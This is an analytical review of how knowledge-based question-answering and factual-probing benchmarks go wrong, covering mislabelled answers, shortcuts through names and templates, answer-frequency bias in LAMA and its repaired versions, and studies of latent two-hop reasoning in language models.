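InfoSeek is a benchmark of questions about things in pictures. Its makers took the answers from Wikidata, but systems have to look for them in Wikipedia articles. Ma, Rayeed and colleagues (2026) found in *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks* that the two sources often don't match. InfoSeek gives the elevation of the Wright Brothers National Memorial as 10 feet, which the article doesn't mention. It gives the mass of a McLaren car as 1,302 kg, while the article gives 1,301 kg.

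A language model checked each answer against the article and found about 22% of InfoSeek's answers unsupported, compared with about 1% for E-VQA, a similar test whose answers came from the articles themselves. This is good evidence that the problem came from pairing Wikidata answers with separately written articles. The test is supposed to reward finding and reading the right article, not recalling facts. On an unsupported item, however, a system that finds the right article and reads it perfectly still loses the point, while a model that happens to have memorized the Wikidata figure gets it.

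Ambiguous questions were even more common. Ma and colleagues classed 47% of the InfoSeek questions and 59% of the E-VQA questions as ambiguous. For example, "How big can this plant become?" could be about height or width.

The repair removed an InfoSeek item only if two language models agreed that the article didn't support the answer. Other items got a corrected answer or a more specific question. This left 58,285 of the 71,335 items. On a sample of 200 repaired questions, people who had the right article gave the expected answer 91.5% of the time.

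The errors had affected comparisons between systems. On 1,924 InfoSeek questions, the repair raised the score of the system IBA from 34.5% to 42.4% but that of ReflectiVA only from 37.3% to 38.1%, so IBA overtook ReflectiVA. The best system, Wiki-PRF, had led IBA by 10.4 points before the repair and led by 1.2 afterward. Rewording the questions seems to have helped more than correcting the answers. Among questions for which the system EchoSight had already found the right article, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 75.1% where only the question had changed, but hardly moved where only the answer had changed.

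### When "not stated" does not mean "false"

Knowledge bases mostly record what is true, so a program that needs a wrong option tends to pick a statement the knowledge base does not contain. Under the closed-world assumption, missing statements count as false, but in an incomplete knowledge base they may well be true. One Dynamic-KGQA question asks which American professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison worked in the city where Charles V. Bardeen died. The benchmark accepts only one name, although any American professor at that university would be a correct answer.

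OWL ontologies follow the open-world assumption, so a reasoner treats a statement as false only if it contradicts the ontology. Vaidya and colleagues generated wrong options by altering a correct definition and then had a reasoner check each one. A materials-science ontology, PMDco, defines a grain boundary as having exactly two members, each a crystal with some angle of misalignment. Altering that definition can produce options that are wrong in quite different ways:

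| Relation to the ontology | Example of a wrong option | Pizza ontology | PMDco | Disease ontology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts it | Exactly one crystal | 43.5% | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| True, but less precise than the right answer | At least one crystal | 35.1% | 36.8% | 52.3% |
| Neither provable nor contradictory | Exactly two alloy crystals | 20.2% | 61.4% | 45.7% |
| True, but about something else | Part of a polycrystal | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

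A reasoner can refute an option only if the ontology contains something that rules it out, such as a declaration that two categories never overlap. The pizza ontology, a teaching example, has 77 such declarations for 85 categories, while the disease ontology has only 26 for 9,969. As a result, very few of the wrong options in the two scientific ontologies are provably false. Over a third are provably true and count as wrong only because the question asks which option "best" describes the term.

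The six models scored between 41.1% and 76.8%, where guessing would give 25%. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, did best on all three ontologies. An expert might defend some of the answers marked wrong. The questions also don't supply the ontology's axioms, so a model has to know or guess how its makers defined, for example, a grain boundary. Vaidya and colleagues suggest asking about statements that follow from an ontology but do not appear in it, which would better separate reasoning from familiarity. Their first trial produced 191 more questions about pizza.

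### What a query or a calculation can guarantee

After their audit, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues built a question generator called KGQAGen. It starts from an entity such as the Nobel Prize and collects up to about 15 neighbouring facts from Wikidata. GPT-4.1 then judges whether these facts are enough for a question of at least two hops, and if not, it names entities to explore further. Once there are enough, the model writes a question, an answer and a database query. The program runs the query on Wikidata and accepts the item if the result matches the answer. If they differ, a smaller model may revise the query up to three times before the program discards the item.

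Of 15,451 generated items, 10,787 passed the check, and the annotators judged 289 of a random 300 (96%) correct, a big improvement on the older sets. The check can still miss errors because Wikidata itself can be wrong and a query can match the answer without matching the question. Revising a query until it returns the expected answer could also hide a mistake, though the 96% result suggests this is rare.

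*DRBENCHER* (Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian, 2026) presents a benchmark generator that computes its answers with code. For example, it can take a mountain's elevation and calculate the air pressure at the top. A language model then describes the mountain through clues without naming it, so whoever answers has to identify the mountain, find its elevation and calculate the pressure.

Human reviewers accepted 76% of the 354 questions. Stale or incorrect data caused 30 of the 86 errors, mostly in company finances. The other 56 arose when the data was turned into questions. Of these, 24 had clues that did not identify a single entity, 19 included details made up by the language model, and 9 had the wrong entity. The last 4 attached a fact to the wrong entity in a chain of linked entities. For example, Nufenen Pass lies in the Lepontine Alps, which border the Uri Alps, but one question described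 the pass itself as bordering the Uri Alps. Executing code helps prevent arithmetic mistakes, but it does not prevent any of these errors.

The 76% is also less reliable than it appears. Two people reviewed 159 items and agreed on 76.1% of them, which gives a reliability score of only 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The first author made the final decisions.

Filtering for difficulty may have made the error rate worse. Lee and colleagues discarded questions that a language model could already solve, either from memory or with tools. A model rarely "solves" a question with a wrong label, so bad items tend to survive. Let e be the share of faulty items before filtering and s the share of sound items that the model solves. If the model never matches a faulty label, the faulty share afterwards is

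e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − s)).

If 6% of the items were faulty and the model solved 80% of the sound ones, keeping only the questions it failed would raise the faulty share to 24%, which is what the reviewers found. The actual error rate and solve rate may have been different, but any test filtered this way has the same problem.

### Correct answers that need no reasoning

A query or a reasoner checks one item at a time, so it doesn't show whether a model can guess the answer from memory or from patterns across many items. Partial-input tests look for some of these patterns by removing part of an item and checking whether models can still answer.

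FreeBaseQA had the cleanest labels in the audit of 16 datasets, yet GPT-4o answered 90.39% of its questions without access to the knowledge base. Most of the questions are about a single well-known fact, such as who wrote *Future Shock*.

KGQAGen's questions are harder, but models can still answer many of them from memory. With a scorer that accepts different wordings, GPT-4o scored 54.2% when given only the question. The best system that let GPT-4o search the knowledge base scored 60.2%, and giving it the relevant facts raised the score to 84.9%. When a model answers a two-hop question from memory, it may have recalled both facts or linked the first name directly to the last, and the label is the same either way.

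Most InfoSeek images show one main subject, so a system can also take a shortcut by matching the whole image to find the right article. Ma and colleagues placed a second picture from the same category beside the first and specified in the question which one it was about. The share of cases in which the right article came first fell from 43.5% to 14.7%. Adding only a blank panel reduced the share to 26.2%, so part of the drop came from the new layout.

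Zhou and colleagues point out that existing benchmarks often include questions that a system can answer by looking up a single triple in the knowledge base. For example, a system could find Justin Bieber's brother by combining the facts that Jeremy Bieber is Justin's parent and that Jaxon is Jeremy's child. But if the knowledge base already lists Jaxon as Justin's brother, the system doesn't need to combine them.

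BRINK, a benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, removes the direct triple and keeps the longer path. A program searches the knowledge base for rules such as "a child of your parent is your brother". It measures each rule's confidence, which is how often the knowledge base contains the rule's conclusion when the rule's conditions are met. The program then deletes conclusions that a rule can recover, and GPT-4 writes questions about them. Zhou and colleagues tested six systems on three knowledge bases. Among the questions a system got right, the share in which it found the deleted answer was lower after the deletion in every case.

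They take this as evidence of limited reasoning, and it probably is, but the rules are weaker than the word "logical" suggests. The minimum confidence was only 0.3. The rule about brothers also applies to sisters, and it implies that Justin is his own brother. One BRINK example infers that a child's uncle is the father's brother, although the uncle could be on the mother's side. A careful system might reject some of these inferences. However, under the closed-world assumption, confidence counts every unrecorded conclusion as a failure, so a rule may be more reliable than its score if the knowledge base is incomplete.

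BRINK normally replaces the names of people and things with random numbers, so that a system has to rely on the knowledge base. When Zhou and colleagues put the real names back, scores rose markedly, although the facts and the paths between them were unchanged. Freebase's official identifiers, which are as unique as names but look like "/m/02mjmr", gave almost no advantage over random numbers.

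## Answers given away by names and wording

The answers to some questions about a single fact are easy to guess from the wording alone. For example, "The Fiat Multipla is produced by ____" contains the answer. Partial-input tests can find items like this.

### What deleting part of an item can show

Deleting different parts of an item tests for different cues. Removing the subject turns "Dante was born in ____" into "____ was born in ____", which a model can answer correctly only from the template or by luck. Removing the relation leaves only the name, and "Dante" alone may be enough to suggest Italy. If an item also includes a passage of context and a model still answers correctly without it, the model didn't need the passage.

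The method became well known in natural language inference, where a model reads a premise and decides whether a hypothesis follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. Crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses for SNLI, a large dataset for this task, and their habits left cues. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) note in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* that words such as "sleeping" and "cat" often appeared in hypotheses that contradicted the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, trained a model on the hypotheses alone. It got 70% right, while guessing among the three labels would get about a third. The same type of model got 91% with both sentences.

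These figures show that many SNLI items can be guessed, but a model given both sentences may not have guessed them. To test this, Srikanth and Rudinger took items that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-matching model had answered correctly, and rewrote each premise so that the correct answer changed. In one item, the hypothesis had a girl riding her ox in a desert. The original premise put her in a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis, and the new one put her in the Sahara. A model that didn't use the premise would repeat its old answer and be wrong. The full model averaged 73% on the 300 edited SNLI items, so it usually used the premise, but it scored only 42% when the answer changed from "neither" to "follows".

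If the premise is deleted, a model trained on complete items may just be reacting to the unfamiliar format when it answers. Elazar and colleagues instead replaced the premise with one from another item, which almost always makes "neither" the correct answer, and counted how often the model changed its answer. They ran similar swaps on ten datasets and found that how much models relied on partial cues depended mainly on the dataset. With more worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 became more accurate but less sensitive to the swaps.

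An item can still contain cues when a guesser scores low on a partial-input test, because the guesser may have missed them.

### The cues in LAMA

LAMA, the fact-completion test from 2019, is the best-studied case. Its largest part has 34,039 Wikidata facts under 41 relations, with one handwritten template per relation. BERT-large got 32.3% of them right. A knowledge base that a program had extracted from text, with some help in matching names, got 33.8%. Petroni and colleagues suggested that language models might one day become an alternative to such knowledge bases. They also reported the score for always giving the most common answer to each relation:

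| Type of relation | Example | Facts | Constant guess | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One to one | capital of | 937 | 1.8% | 74.5% |
| Many to one | place of birth | 20,006 | 23.9% | 34.2% |
| Many to many | shares a border with | 13,096 | 22.0% | 24.3% |
| All | | 34,039 | 22.0% | 32.3% |

BERT-large got many capitals right, where giving the same answer every time would almost always fail. On the many-to-many relations, it beat that constant guess by only 2.3 points. Petroni and colleagues warned at the time that BERT might be right for the wrong reasons, because it had learned which words tend to occur together.

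Later researchers identified several lexical cues. The most obvious is an answer that appears in the subject's name, as "Fiat" does in "Fiat Multipla". Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, found this cue in 12% of LAMA's facts and in 81% of those about manufacturers.

A personal name can also suggest a country or language. BERT correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but it may have guessed from his name, because it answered Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. Poerner and colleagues list five French-speaking actors, and Marais is the only one BERT got right. They chose the five as an illustration, so the list can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

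Some templates favour one answer regardless of the subject. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, gave BERT-base the template "____ is affiliated with the ____ religion" without a subject. The model assigned about 90% probability to "Christian", and also predicted "Christian" when the subject was Afghanistan.

Added context can also give away the answer. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) discuss prompts that put a sentence such as "Jobs lives in California" before "Jobs was born in ____". They found that added context helped mainly when it contained the answer. When they masked the answer in the context, BERT's predictions still improved if it could work out the masked word from the rest.

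### What a constant guess scores

The answers in LAMA are very unevenly distributed. According to Xu and colleagues, "jazz" makes up over 70% of the answers for the genre relation, so a program that always answers "jazz" scores over 70% on genre without using any information about the musicians.

LAMA's overall score is the average over its relations. If pᵣ is the share of the most common answer for relation r, the best constant guess scores

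(p₁ + p₂ + … + p₄₁) / 41.

Genre alone therefore adds 0.70/41, or 1.7 percentage points. Two other relations are about as lopsided. French is the answer for 60% of native-language items, and Antarctica for 72% of continent items. Together, the three contribute 4.9 of the 22.0 points that a constant guess scores.

However, BERT had no training on LAMA, so it couldn't learn from the test that "jazz" is the common answer. When Xu and colleagues always gave the answer that BERT-base favoured for the handwritten template, they scored 5.2%. They considered only answers of the right type, such as religions for a religion question, which slightly inflates this figure.

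The choice of guessing rate makes a big difference to how much BERT seems to know. Suppose it knows a share k of the facts and guesses the others correctly at a rate g. Its score s is then k + (1 − k)g, so

k = (s − g) / (1 − g).

BERT-base scored 31.1%. If it correctly guesses 22.0% of the facts it hasn't stored, that score implies it has stored about 12% of all the facts tested. If it correctly guesses only 5.2%, the estimate rises to about 27%. Additional correct guesses based on names would lower both estimates.

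### Two repaired versions

Poerner and colleagues made LAMA-UHN ("unhelpful names") by removing LAMA items whose answers are easy to guess from names. They first deleted every item whose answer appears in the subject's name. Then they prompted BERT to predict the language, city or country in which each part of a person's name is common. They deleted the item if the correct answer was among BERT's top three predictions for either the first or last name.

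| Model | Original LAMA | Answers in names removed | Revealing personal names also removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 29.2% | 22.3% | 20.2% |
| BERT-large | 30.6% | 24.6% | 23.0% |
| E-BERT-replace | 29.1% | 29.2% | 28.2% |

E-BERT-replace, a version of BERT-base that receives a vector learned from Wikipedia in place of the subject's name, had almost the same score after filtering. This is good evidence that BERT's score dropped because it lost helpful names, and that the remaining facts were not much harder. However, the filter for personal names relies on BERT's own associations, so it also deletes facts that BERT could infer from the name but may also have learned. The simpler filter, which doesn't have this bias, accounts for 6.9 of the 9.0 points BERT-base lost.

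Removing questions whose names give away the answer doesn't stop some answers from being much more common than others. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, report that giving the same answer to every question about a relation scores 23.8% on the Wikidata part of LAMA-UHN, slightly more than on LAMA. BERT-base scores 21.8% there, lower than this guess, even though the guess ignores the subject.

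Cao and colleagues dealt with the uneven answers by building WIKI-UNI. It uses the same 41 relations as LAMA, but within each relation every answer is correct equally often.

| Average over relations | LAMA | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|
| Items covered by the five most common correct answers | 48.0% | 7.8% |
| Items covered by BERT-large's five most common answers | 57.9% | 52.2% |
| Best constant guess | 22.0% | 1.7% |
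| BERT-large's score | 30.4% | 16.5% |

BERT-large's predictions were concentrated on a few answers in both LAMA and WIKI-UNI, even though the correct answers in WIKI-UNI were spread out. Its score fell by almost half from LAMA to WIKI-UNI. Cao and colleagues conclude that its performance on LAMA mostly reflected a chance match between the templates and LAMA's answers.

That conclusion seems too strong. BERT-large scored almost ten times as high as the best constant guess on WIKI-UNI but only about 1.4 times as high on LAMA, so its lower score on WIKI-UNI is clearer evidence of knowledge. Part of the drop may also come from harder facts. An even spread of answers includes more obscure ones, and Petroni and colleagues had found that BERT did better on answers that appeared often in its training text.

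Larger models also benefit from uneven answer distributions. In tests by Xu and colleagues, Llama 2 7B, released in 2023, scored 51.9% on LAMA, 46.7% on LAMA-UHN and 27.5% on WIKI-UNI. Its proportional drop from LAMA to WIKI-UNI was about the same as BERT-base's. Its drop on LAMA-UHN was much smaller, perhaps because the name filter targets BERT's guesses.

A model's bias toward certain answers can also mask facts it has learned. To correct for this bias, Xu and colleagues ran each template without a subject and subtracted the model's internal vector at the blank from the vector for the full question. After this correction, BERT-base correctly answered "Muslim" instead of "Christian" for Albanians. Llama 2's score rose to 31.9% on WIKI-UNI and fell to 48.4% on LAMA, as expected if the templates had been raising its LAMA score and lowering its WIKI-UNI score.

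### How a tuned prompt learns the answers

Petroni and colleagues called their scores a lower bound on what BERT knows, because a better template might bring out more facts. Other researchers then searched for better templates, using Wikidata facts that were not in LAMA. These training facts still show which answers are common, even though knowing where Dante was born doesn't tell anyone where John Donne was born.

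OptiPrompt, the method of Zhong and colleagues, replaces the template's words with vectors. It leaves BERT's weights alone and adjusts the vectors to minimise

−(1/n) × Σ log P(correct answer | subject, prompt)

over n training facts. Now suppose a prompt made BERT ignore the subject entirely. This quantity would then be smallest when BERT's probabilities matched the frequencies of the answers in the training facts. The search therefore rewards a prompt for learning that most musicians in the data play jazz, even if it brings out no new knowledge about any of them.

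For places of work, Cao and colleagues found that the template "x used to work in y" scored 11.0%, while "x was born in y" scored 40.3%. The second template is about birthplace, but it tends to produce answers closer to LAMA's. AutoPrompt, an earlier method that searches for strings of words to use as prompts, found one for the relation "position held" that made BERT answer "bishop" for every item.

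Zhong and colleagues measured how well LAMA's answers could be predicted from the training facts alone. Always giving the most common training answer scored 17.3%. A Naive Bayes classifier, which learns how often each word in a subject's name appears with each answer, scored 24.6%. It reached 62.0% on questions about manufacturers, for example by learning that names containing "BMW" usually have the answer BMW.

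They also tuned prompts for a copy of BERT with random weights. This network contains no facts about the world, so any success must come from the training facts. OptiPrompt still got some questions right, mostly by finding the most common answer.

Finally, they split LAMA into easy and hard facts. They trained Naive Bayes and two copies of BERT, one partly and one fully randomised, on the Wikidata facts. A fact counted as easy if any of these three models could predict it, and as hard otherwise.

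| Prompt | All facts | Easy (10,546) | Hard (23,493) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 31.1% | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| AutoPrompt | 42.2% | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6% | 75.6% | 33.0% |

AutoPrompt improved on the handwritten templates by 26.7 points on easy facts but only 2.4 on hard ones, so nearly all of its advantage could have come from learning the answers. OptiPrompt gained 8.7 points on hard facts, which suggests that it also helped BERT recall more. The split doesn't show how BERT reached any single answer, because BERT may recall an easy fact rather than guess it, and some hard facts may be guessable in ways that nobody tried.

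In one easy LAMA item, the model has to say what Milwaukee Mitchell International Airport is named after, and the answer counted as correct is Milwaukee. BERT answered "Mitchell" with the handwritten template, which is at least as good an answer, since the airport honours General Billy Mitchell. With the tuned prompts it answered "Milwaukee" and was marked correct.

### Filters for individual predictions

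In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) checked 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, had completed correctly. Other researchers had used these completions to study how models recall facts, assuming that a correct answer meant recall.

Their name filter asks the model in which country or city a person's name is common, and flags the original prediction if it appears among the top ten answers. Their prompt filter replaces the subject with a word such as "he" or "it" and looks for the same prediction in the new top ten. The filters flagged 510 predictions, or 42%:

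| Possible cue | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Template only | 335 |
| Name only | 155 |
| Both | 20 |
| Neither | 699 |

The name filter could be applied to only 205 of the predictions, and it flagged 175 of them.

A flag shows only that the model could have guessed the answer, and a top-ten match is a loose standard. The filters flagged 47% of the predictions about subjects with fewer than 1,000 Wikipedia page views and 41% of those about more popular subjects. If the flags closely tracked guessing, this gap should be much larger, because the model is less likely to have memorised facts about obscure subjects.

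The filters also miss some guesses. Saynova and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL made-up subjects and found 1,771 confident predictions that no filter flagged. For example, the model associated the invented Nina Schopenhauer with philosophy, presumably because of Arthur Schopenhauer.

Researchers examined the model's internal activity to better understand how it produced its answers. They assembled separate sets of answers the model probably recalled, answers based on names or templates, unsure guesses, and ordinary text. A small network identified the correct set from measurements inside the model 72% to 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. This is promising, but the sets also contain different kinds of subjects, so the network may partly have learned to tell famous names from invented ones.

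### Changing the logical words

A related check applies to reasoning questions, where the familiar wording of a whole problem may give away the answer. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi, 2026) changed logical words in questions from FOLIO, Logical Deduction (puzzles about the order of objects) and AR-LSAT (puzzles from a law school admission test). For example, "the blue book is to the right of the yellow book" might become "the blue book is to the left of the yellow book". Although this changes a premise, a solver confirmed that the answer stayed the same. A language model rewrote the sentences, and human reviewers accepted 89 of 90 sampled rewrites.

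They tested four sizes of Gemma 3, along with Llama 3 8B, Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table gives results for two of the stronger open models after two edits. A flip is a change from right to wrong or vice versa.

| Model | Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Edited items that flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | FOLIO | 81.2% | 82.1% | 26.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Logical Deduction | 84.3% | 84.7% | 12.2% |
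| Gemma 3 27B | AR-LSAT | 32.6% | 32.2% | 23.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | FOLIO | 88.0% | 84.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | Logical Deduction | 96.0% | 95.7% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | AR-LSAT | 84.8% | 82.2% | 21.4% |

Accuracy hardly moved, partly because answers that changed from right to wrong were offset by others that changed from wrong to right. The accuracy figures also include questions that had no valid second edit, for which the model's original answer was counted again. Only 26 of the 117 FOLIO questions had a second edit. Qwen lost five correct answers and gained one among those 26, so its accuracy fell by 15 points on them but by only 3.4 points across all 117.

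Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its answer on 19.2% of the FOLIO items after two edits and on none of the Logical Deduction items. The samples are so small that a few answers change these percentages a lot, and a model whose answers vary from run to run would also change its answer on some unedited questions.

When a single edit changed the correct answer, accuracy on FOLIO fell by 4.7 to 29.3 points across the seven open models. Single edits that kept the answer moved accuracy by less than 6 points in either direction. The models gave the original, now wrong, answer to between 16% and 42% of the changed FOLIO questions. Thatikonda and colleagues see this as a possible sign that the models had learned the original questions and answers. They may be right, but FOLIO has only three possible answers, so a model that makes an unrelated mistake would give the original answer about half the time. The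 changed questions may also be harder.

### When a name-based guess is a fault

One could object that these cues reflect real knowledge about the world. People with Italian names often do speak Italian, and Fiat does make the Fiat Multipla. Reasoning from such cues is sensible, and it would be odd to penalise a model for it.

Whether guessing from names is a fault depends on what the score is supposed to show. It is a serious fault if the score is meant to show that a model knows facts about particular people or could replace a knowledge base. The guesses are wrong for people whose lives don't match what their names suggest, and a user can't tell the wrong answers from the right ones. Zhong and colleagues warn that tuning a model to predict facts is likely to end up teaching it stereotypes.

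For a claim about average accuracy, guessing is fine if the test has the same mix of questions as the intended use. LAMA fails this condition because 70% of its music entries are jazz, a mix few people would want in a music database. WIKI-UNI's even spread isn't realistic either. Veseli, Singhania and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language Models for Knowledge Base Completion*, used a random sample of over 3.9 million Wikidata facts, which better matches the task of extending Wikidata. They found that biases in earlier benchmarks had made language models look better at this task than they were.

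Good guesses are part of what a test should measure if its purpose is to find out what a model has learned about names and the world in general. But they undermine a claim about multi-step reasoning, even if they are always right, because the model can skip the steps. Designers of two-hop questions therefore filter out guessable items.

Designers of a knowledge test could also report accuracy separately for people whose names suggest the wrong answer, such as French speakers with Italian names. A model that has learned the facts should do about as well on them as on equally famous people with typical names, while one that relies on names should do much worse.

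## Two-step questions answered without the middle step

A model that answers a two-hop question without finding the bridge entity still gets full marks. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, define the form as two triples in which the object of the first is the subject of the second:

(e₁, r₁, e₂), (e₂, r₂, e₃).

The question states e₁, r₁ and r₂, leaves out the bridge entity e₂, and asks for e₃. Their example is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The second example below asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born.

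| | Song question | Olympics question |
|---|---|---|
| e₁ | Imagine | Scarlett Johansson |
| r₁ | performer | year of birth |
| e₂ (unstated) | John Lennon | 1984 |
| r₂ | spouse | host country of the Summer Olympics |
| e₃ (answer) | Yoko Ono | United States |

Most of these studies make the model answer immediately, so any middle step is latent, meaning that it happens inside the network. A model that can first write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, can write "John Lennon" and then recall who Lennon married, which makes the middle step visible.

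A model can skip the bridge if e₁ and e₃ often appear together in its training text. Articles about "Imagine" often mention Yoko Ono, so a model may connect her with the song without using Lennon. The Olympics question has the same problem, because Johansson is American and her name often appears near "United States". The United States is also the best guess from r₂ alone, because it has hosted more Summer Games than any other country.

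A model can also fail simply because it doesn't know one of the two facts. Researchers often allow for this by counting only the questions for which the model gets both single hops right:

composition rate = (both hops and the two-hop question correct) / (both hops correct).

A low rate means the model has the facts but doesn't combine them. A high rate is harder to interpret, because a lucky guess of "Yoko Ono" also counts as a success.

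### Asking again with a piece missing

Biran and colleagues built 82,020 two-hop queries from Wikidata. They chose bridge entities with many recorded facts, linked them to other entities through a fixed list of relations, and wrote a template for each relation by hand. They then used two partial-input tests to look for shortcuts. For the song question, the shortened prompts are:

- "The spouse of the performer is", which leaves out e₁ and catches popular answers.
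- "The spouse of Imagine is", which leaves out r₁ and catches a direct link between the song and Ono.

If a model answered "Yoko Ono" to either one, they dropped the query for that model. This removed between 9.7% (Pythia 12B) and 14.2% (Llama 3 70B) of the queries.

These percentages may understate the problem, because every dropped query is one the model can answer correctly. If a model gets 20% of all the queries right, including the 14% it can answer from a shortened prompt, shortcuts could explain 70% of its correct answers.

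The filters also miss some shortcuts. "The spouse of Imagine is" is an odd prompt because a song can't have a spouse, so a model may give an unrelated answer even if the link between the song and Ono helps it with the full question. The filters check only the model's top answer, so they would miss a link that makes Ono the second choice, even though the rest of the full question could move her to first. A model might also have learned "spouse of the performer of" as if it were a single relation, a possibility that Biran and colleagues mention and that neither deletion would detect.

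They also looked for the bridge entity inside the models with Patchscopes, a method that copies an internal vector into another prompt and has the model describe it. At the last word of the first hop ("Imagine"), they found the bridge entity in 46% to 75% of the cases that the models answered correctly, which is decent evidence that the models often work out the middle step. But they found it about as often, in 41% to 78% of cases, when the models answered incorrectly despite knowing both facts. So finding "John Lennon" inside the network doesn't show that the model used that entity to reach the answer.

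### Checking the text

SOCRATES, a benchmark from 2024, tries to rule out links between e₁ and e₃ by searching text for them. Its makers first looked for combinations of relations in which e₁ and e₃ have little reason to appear together. A question that leads from a person to their country of birth, for example, would be a poor test, because the person's name and the country usually appear in the same articles.

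Next they searched large collections of training text and excluded a question if e₁ and e₃ appeared in the same document. Companies rarely publish the training text of commercial models, so web search served as a further check. They also removed questions whose answers a model could guess from the popularity of an answer or from part of a name. This left 7,232 queries.

The results depended heavily on the type of bridge entity. The best models had a composition rate of about 80% when the bridge was a country and about 5% when it was a year. The models did far better when they could write out their reasoning, so they had stored the facts and the questions were answerable.

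With a gap this large, an average over all the questions mostly reflects the mix of bridge types. A model with these rates would average 42.5% on a test with equal numbers of country and year questions, but 12.5% on a test with one country question for every nine year questions. Filtering changes the mix because people and countries appear together in text very often.

A text search is stricter than deleting words from a prompt, but it may miss nicknames and translated names. Two entities can also be associated without sharing a document. A model that has learned that Johansson is American may lean towards American answers, including ones that no article about her mentions.

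### Facts that never appeared together

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem by fine-tuning models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts and then asking two-hop questions about them. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could succeed when one fact was invented and the other real. That success is strong evidence of latent reasoning, because no earlier text could have linked the invented fact to the answer.

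The failure with two invented facts is harder to interpret. Perhaps the models can't combine facts reliably, or perhaps fine-tuning stores facts in a form that is hard to combine. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found support for the second explanation by training a small transformer from scratch on abstract symbols. It learned every single fact, but its two-hop training questions used only some of them. They then tested it on new two-hop questions:

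| First fact appeared in two-hop training | Second fact appeared in two-hop training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Perfect |
| No | Yes | Clear improvement late in training |
| Yes | No | Near chance |
| No | No | Near chance |

The second fact is the one that matters because of the order of the layers. In a single-hop question, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only pass it to the output. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the bridge entity, and the upper layers then have to look up the second fact. They never learned to do that for facts that appeared in training only on their own.

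Biran and colleagues had suspected something similar in real language models. They took questions that a model got wrong, copied an internal vector from a later layer back into an earlier one, and let the model continue. For up to 66% of these questions, at least one of the many layer pairs they tried produced the right answer, which is a generous way to count. Zhang, Wang and colleagues got a more practical improvement from a looped network, which passes its output through the same layers a second time and so can look up the second fact in the same layers as the first.

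*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports the same kind of failure in questions such as "What is the birthday of X's friend?" The friend was one of 100,000 individuals, so guessing was nearly useless. For individuals held out of the two-hop training, models mostly failed to answer such questions even when they could name the friend and give the friend's birthday.

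Stating the facts in the prompt doesn't always help either. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test with three birth years, three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and a question about a birth year. Guessing among the three years gives 33.3% accuracy. No model reliably did better, including the largest, which had 8 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens. The largest models had a small advantage, but most of it disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text came before the question.

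A wrong answer to a two-hop benchmark question is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the facts. It may not show that the model can't reason either, if the model would answer correctly with a chain of thought.

### Newer models

Commercial models have become much better at answering two-hop questions without writing out the middle step. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, used numbers to connect unrelated facts. One question is which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. He died at 86, so the answer is radon, and few writers would have a reason to mention Tesla and radon together.

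Greenblatt chose templates with many possible answers, so that always giving the most likely one would score under 5%. The templates also avoid phrases such as "the 17th US president", which a model may treat as another name for Andrew Johnson. Some prompts followed the question with the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler. The filler contains no information about the answer, but it gives the model more computation before it responds.

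| Model | Two hops | Two hops with filler | Three hops | Three hops with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4, from 2023, got 9.7% of the two-hop questions right. All the models were at or near chance on four hops.

Written reasoning makes a very large difference. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single hops correctly, and 96.8% of the multi-hop questions when it could reason first. Without reasoning, it did worse on the multi-hop questions than Opus 4. If recalling the two facts were the only difficulty, a model that is right 99.7% of the time on each would answer about 99.4% of the two-hop questions correctly, so nearly all the loss comes from combining the facts.

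The Gemini figures are less certain because Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off. Greenblatt used a workaround and counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong, but still estimated a slightly less than 10% chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated the scores. Scores also depend on which facts are used. On a subset with better-known facts, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%.

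OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can handle longer chains. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning ...*, wrote 24 prompts, ran each at least 20 times, and compared Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did at least as well on every prompt, and the service reported no reasoning tokens for either model.

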